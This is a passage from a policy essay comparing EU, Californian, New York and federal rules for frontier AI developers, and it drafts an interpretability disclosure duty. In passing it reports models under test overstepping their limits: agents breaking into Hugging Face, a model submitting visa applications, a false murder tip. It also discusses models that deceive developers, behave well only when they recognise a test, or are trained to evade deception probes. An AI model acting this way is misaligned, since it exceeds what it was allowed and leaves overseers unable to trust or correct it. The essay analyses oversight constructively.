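In practice, staffing and access to information limit these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Apollo Research assigned six people to its pilot at OpenAI, so the whole unit could manage about six such projects at a time if it did nothing else. The AI Office also depends on hearing about problems. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had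 learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints and for confidential reports from people who work with developers.

A developer might also argue that the Act does not apply to a model it has not released, because the Act's definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Until a court decides, it will be unclear whether the EU's rules cover internal tests, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened and where frontier developers most need oversight.

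### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

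SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about unreleased models. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, and the developer must regularly send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

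New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, closely follows SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers disclose? | Documentation, training summary, risk assessments, serious incidents | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use risks, critical incidents | Much the same as in California |
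| To whom? | Mostly the AI Office | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public and the new state office |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The attorney general can sue, but nobody routinely inspects models | The new office; the attorney general can sue |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
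| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Is interpretability work compulsory? | No | No | No |

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion under Article 101 of the EU's law and $1 million under California's. The EU can also impose the same fine on a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. The EU's law gives an authority more power to check whether developers' disclosures are true, although California's makes more information public.

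Both state laws use a fixed amount of computation to decide which models they cover. As developers find more efficient training methods, a new model could be more dangerous than its predecessors and still fall below the threshold.

### Does any law require developers to look inside their models?

None of the three laws obliges a developer to find out how its model works. A company could satisfy SB 53 by testing its models' behaviour and publishing the results, without examining any activations. The EU code comes closest, since it can oblige a signatory to show activations to outside evaluators, though the evaluators need not study them. METR's (2025) safety framework template, which is based on the code, includes chain-of-thought transparency among its possible safeguards.

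This could change without new legislation, because Article 55 holds developers to the "state of the art". If most frontier developers routinely searched their models' internals for signs that the models recognised a test, as Anthropic has done, the Commission could argue that a developer who tested its models only through conversation no longer met that standard.

There are good reasons not to require a particular interpretability method by law. Today's methods are unreliable, and a firm could comply by running a required sparse autoencoder and filing the output without learning anything from it. A requirement to report what the developer examined and what it found would work much better when methods change.

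### What companies promise and publish voluntarily

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Companies agreed to the resulting framework in August, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). As a result, outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

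The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

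The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies have no deadline for completing the audits, so one could meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor before anyone has examined a model.

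The developer would keep most of the power even with a diligent auditor, because it picks the auditor and its own board decides what to do about the findings. The reported terms do not require publication. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but none of the four layers lets one company examine another. The accord does leave room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

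The White House has since been firmer about incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its AI task force took its first action in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A White House warning may well frighten a company more than a $1 million fine, but a later administration could drop the warning without asking Congress.

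*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the best measure of what companies disclose without such pressure. It scores developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

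The researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall overstates how much any one developer retreated. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one.

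### Disclosure on paper

Governments could demand much more than they do now. California has chosen the least demanding option, which is to make developers publish their safety practices. Outsiders can then hold a company to what it has published, and the rule adds little work because the largest developers already write such documents. Anthropic supported this approach in 2025.

A firm can comply with SB 53 while promising very little. The law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so a vague promise such as "we will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk" is legally safer than a specific one such as "we will not use a model internally until two monitors have passed the following tests". This gives the most careful companies a reason to write vaguely. A regulator could counter this by specifying which questions a framework has to answer.

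A stricter rule would make developers report how they examined their models' internals and what they left unexamined. Amodei proposed something like the first requirement in 2025, when he suggested that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The second requirement matters more, because a rating such as Anthropic's "low" risk means little to readers who don't know what the company left unchecked. Assessors such as Transluce already publish the limits of what they saw in their own work.

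The main drawback is that a list of blind spots also helps attackers, as Google's report on disguised cyberattacks did. Developers could give the most sensitive entries to a regulator and publish the rest. A firm that wanted to reveal nothing would list impressive techniques without results, and a reader without training in the field might not notice the omission.

### Deadlines and records

Reporting deadlines are meant to stop companies from withholding bad news. Their supporters include the EU, both states, the White House task force and Amodei. Under the EU code, a developer has two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, then must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The direct cost is modest, but early reports will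 often contain mistakes.

A deadline works only if the company knows about the incident and accepts that it is one. A 15-day limit would not have made Anthropic disclose the false murder tip in Philadelphia any sooner, because it told the police nine days after discovering the tip. The tip also injured nobody, so it would probably not count as a critical incident in California. A deadline for telling the public would have made a difference for Gemini's break-ins, which Google already knew about, but the EU code and SB 53 require companies to report to an authority, not the public.

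The easiest way for a company to meet a reporting deadline without disclosing anything useful is to monitor less, since it has to report only the problems it finds. Rules that set a deadline should therefore also require developers to monitor their internal agents and disclose how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers. Otherwise, developers with better monitoring will report more problems, and their models will look worse than those of developers that monitor less.

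**Preserving readable reasoning** would protect evidence that developers can destroy by accident. Korbak and Balesni's 2025 paper and METR's template both offer some support for this. A rule could require developers to keep raw chains of thought for a fixed time and to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised them.

Storing models' reasoning would cost little. If a service handles ten million exchanges a day and each produces 20 kilobytes of reasoning, a year's worth comes to 73 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month, keeping all of it would cost around $18,000 a year. Privacy and the effect on research are bigger concerns. A model's reasoning often repeats what the user typed, and a strict rule might forbid efficient new models that do most of their reasoning without words.

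A rule that set standards for the content of the reasoning could also backfire by tempting developers to do on purpose what Google did by accident. The rule should therefore require developers to keep the text and leave it alone, even if it looks bad.

### Access for people the developer did not choose

The EU already makes large online platforms open their data to researchers. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets researchers who want to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but must suggest another way to provide the data. Researchers make their results available to the public free of charge.

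A similar rule for AI would let a university team study a closed frontier model without the developer's invitation, perhaps through the structured access that Bucknall and Trager recommend. The Social Science Research Council has made a similar proposal for graduated access. The developer would have to build and secure the interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines the threats to remote evaluations and the safeguards that could protect both the evaluators and the developer's data.

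In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An AI developer could similarly obstruct researchers by offering an interface that was slow, often offline or connected to an outdated model. Under its new regulation, the Commission can specify minimum speed and performance when it requires access for its own evaluations. Researchers would need the same protection.

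**Independent appointment of assessors** would go further, because developers could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. The EU can already appoint its own experts. Amodei would accept assessment by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A common fund could pay the assessors.

Finding independent experts to do this would be harder than funding it. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it has to consider any contract the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. All four organisations now working inside OpenAI have such a contract. The rule does not bar them automatically, but a strict reading would exclude many of the people who know best how to examine a frontier model. A looser reading would admit people who hope the developer will work with them again.

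Another weakness of authorised private assessors is that developers, if allowed to choose among them, could pick the most lenient. The assessor's official authorisation would then make the result look more trustworthy than it was. A regulator could prevent this by assigning assessors itself, at random or in rotation.

### Inspection and the power to block

The strictest rules let a government inspect a model and stop its developer from using or releasing it. The EU has a version of this power. By early December 2026, members of the U.S. Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

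The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its main check would come too late for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during development.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach that stage. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Apollo wants this kind of access to AI companies but lacks the government's authority. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not begin until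 mid-2028.

A power to block a model is the only option on this scale that can prevent harm when a developer disagrees about the risk. It would also do the most harm if used mistakenly, because an unjustified block would keep a useful model from everyone. Governments could abuse it by favouring a friendly company or pressing a developer to change a model's political answers. The critics' fear of AI that serves one powerful person applies to heads of government as much as to chief executives, so inspectors should not be the only people who see the evidence.

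A developer could comply in form only by preparing a model for inspection. A model that recognised tests might behave well for the inspectors, and a company might show them a different version from the one its own staff used. Access to training records and monitoring logs would make such preparation harder, and so would unannounced visits if the inspectors had enough skilled staff to make them.

### Amodei's change of position

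Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has moved most of the way up this scale. In his April 2025 essay, he asked for light disclosure rules on safety practices, including interpretability. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay.

Amodei explains the earlier position by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. For that reason, Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei says the risks have since become clear, and points above all to the ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview to threaten computer security.

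Amodei compares the new proposal to aircraft regulation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds proposals for evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

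The change fits what Amodei argued in 2025, and it would restrict his own company. But the four tests cover only some of the harms that worry the industry's critics. A model could pass all of them and still discriminate against loan applicants, keep lonely people talking to it or quietly favour its owner's opinions.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some merit. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on complying, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Anthropic already does much of what it wants to make compulsory, so a new law would disrupt its rivals more.

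Lawmakers can deal with the cost by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does for its main duties. The proposed wait would also delay the company furthest ahead the most, which makes it an odd request from a leading developer if its only aim is to stay in front. Regulatory capture is a greater danger in the details of the rules, such as letting developers write the tests or choose who applies them. The accord that Trump signed looks worse here than Amodei's plan, because six of the largest companies meet to set the standards and each hires its own auditor.

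Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. Liability has an advantage over inspection because nobody has to predict the harm. But victims have to prove what caused the harm, and to do that they would need the records that the other options are meant to preserve.

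### Buying interpretable models

A government can also influence developers as a customer, without regulating the whole industry. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes uses. An agency would count a system's opacity as part of its cost. For example, it might add 15% to a $10 million bid for a less interpretable model, bringing it to $11.5 million, and buy a more interpretable one for $11 million instead.

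The 15% would be hard to determine because, as the memo acknowledges, nobody can yet rank models by interpretability. The memo proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology start developing measures. Until those measures exist, agencies would have to compare sales claims, and might choose the vendor with the most attractive pictures of its model's features.

An agency could avoid this problem by requiring evidence instead of a score when it buys a model. Its contract could require the developer to disclose its monitors' error rates, retain chains of thought from government work, and give access to an assessor chosen by the agency. Developers that found these terms too burdensome could decline to bid. The agency would benefit most, since a developer could offer these terms only to the government and keep everyone else's version closed. The approach would also depend on agencies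 turning down cheaper or more capable models whose developers refused the terms, and the largest developers may have few competitors.

### A draft duty and an evasive answer

A disclosure rule on interpretability could be fairly short. This draft borrows the five-year record from SB 53 and the size of the fine from the EU:

> Before first using a frontier model internally, before releasing it, and every six months afterwards, the developer must publish a statement of what it has learned from the model's internal activity and written reasoning. For each examination, the statement must give the model version, the method, the number of cases and how the developer chose them. It must also give how often the method misses misconduct or raises false alarms on examples unlike those it was built from, and every result, including those that count against the developer's safety claims. The developer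 must disclose any training that rewarded or penalised what the method measures, and must list the model versions, training stages and kinds of misconduct that nobody examined. A developer that examined nothing must say so. The developer must mark every redaction, keep full records for five years and open them to a regulator-appointed assessor, who may publish a finding that the statement is misleading. A missing item counts as a false statement, for which the regulator may fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly revenue.

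The draft does not require any interpretability work, so it would not force developers to use methods that fail. An invented developer that wanted to reveal as little as possible might file this:

> We examined our model with advanced interpretability methods throughout its development. Our deception probes are 99% accurate and found no evidence of deceptive intent. We have omitted some details for security reasons.

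Every sentence could be true. "Throughout its development" might mean one test near the beginning and another near the end. If one session in 10,000 involved deception, a probe that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, so 99% accuracy doesn't show whether the developer's probe works. The developer might also have trained the model not to trigger the probes, in which case a clean result would be a bad sign.

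This filing would probably pass under a rule that only required companies to describe their use of interpretability, but it fails under the draft. It omits the version, the number of cases, how the developer chose them, both error rates, the effect of training and what nobody examined. A clerk could find these omissions with a checklist, without judging the science.

Suppose the developer then admits that it examined 2,000 of 40 million training sessions, that its staff picked them, and that it found no deception. A reader can work out how little this establishes. Even if the 2,000 had been a random sample and the probe had missed nothing, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 60,000 sessions involved deception. Because the staff picked the sessions, the result does not support even that limit.

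The developer could still run 20 examinations and report the 19 that found nothing. The paragraph forbids this, but only an assessor who read the records would notice, so the rule would be much weaker if the regulator never appointed one.

A developer could also stop examining its models and file a single line saying so. This would be legal and cheap, and the developer would avoid reporting anything embarrassing. A regulator could discourage this by sending its assessors first to the developers that report the least. Otherwise, firms would have a reason to stay opaque, as they do in Lambin and Raizonville's model.
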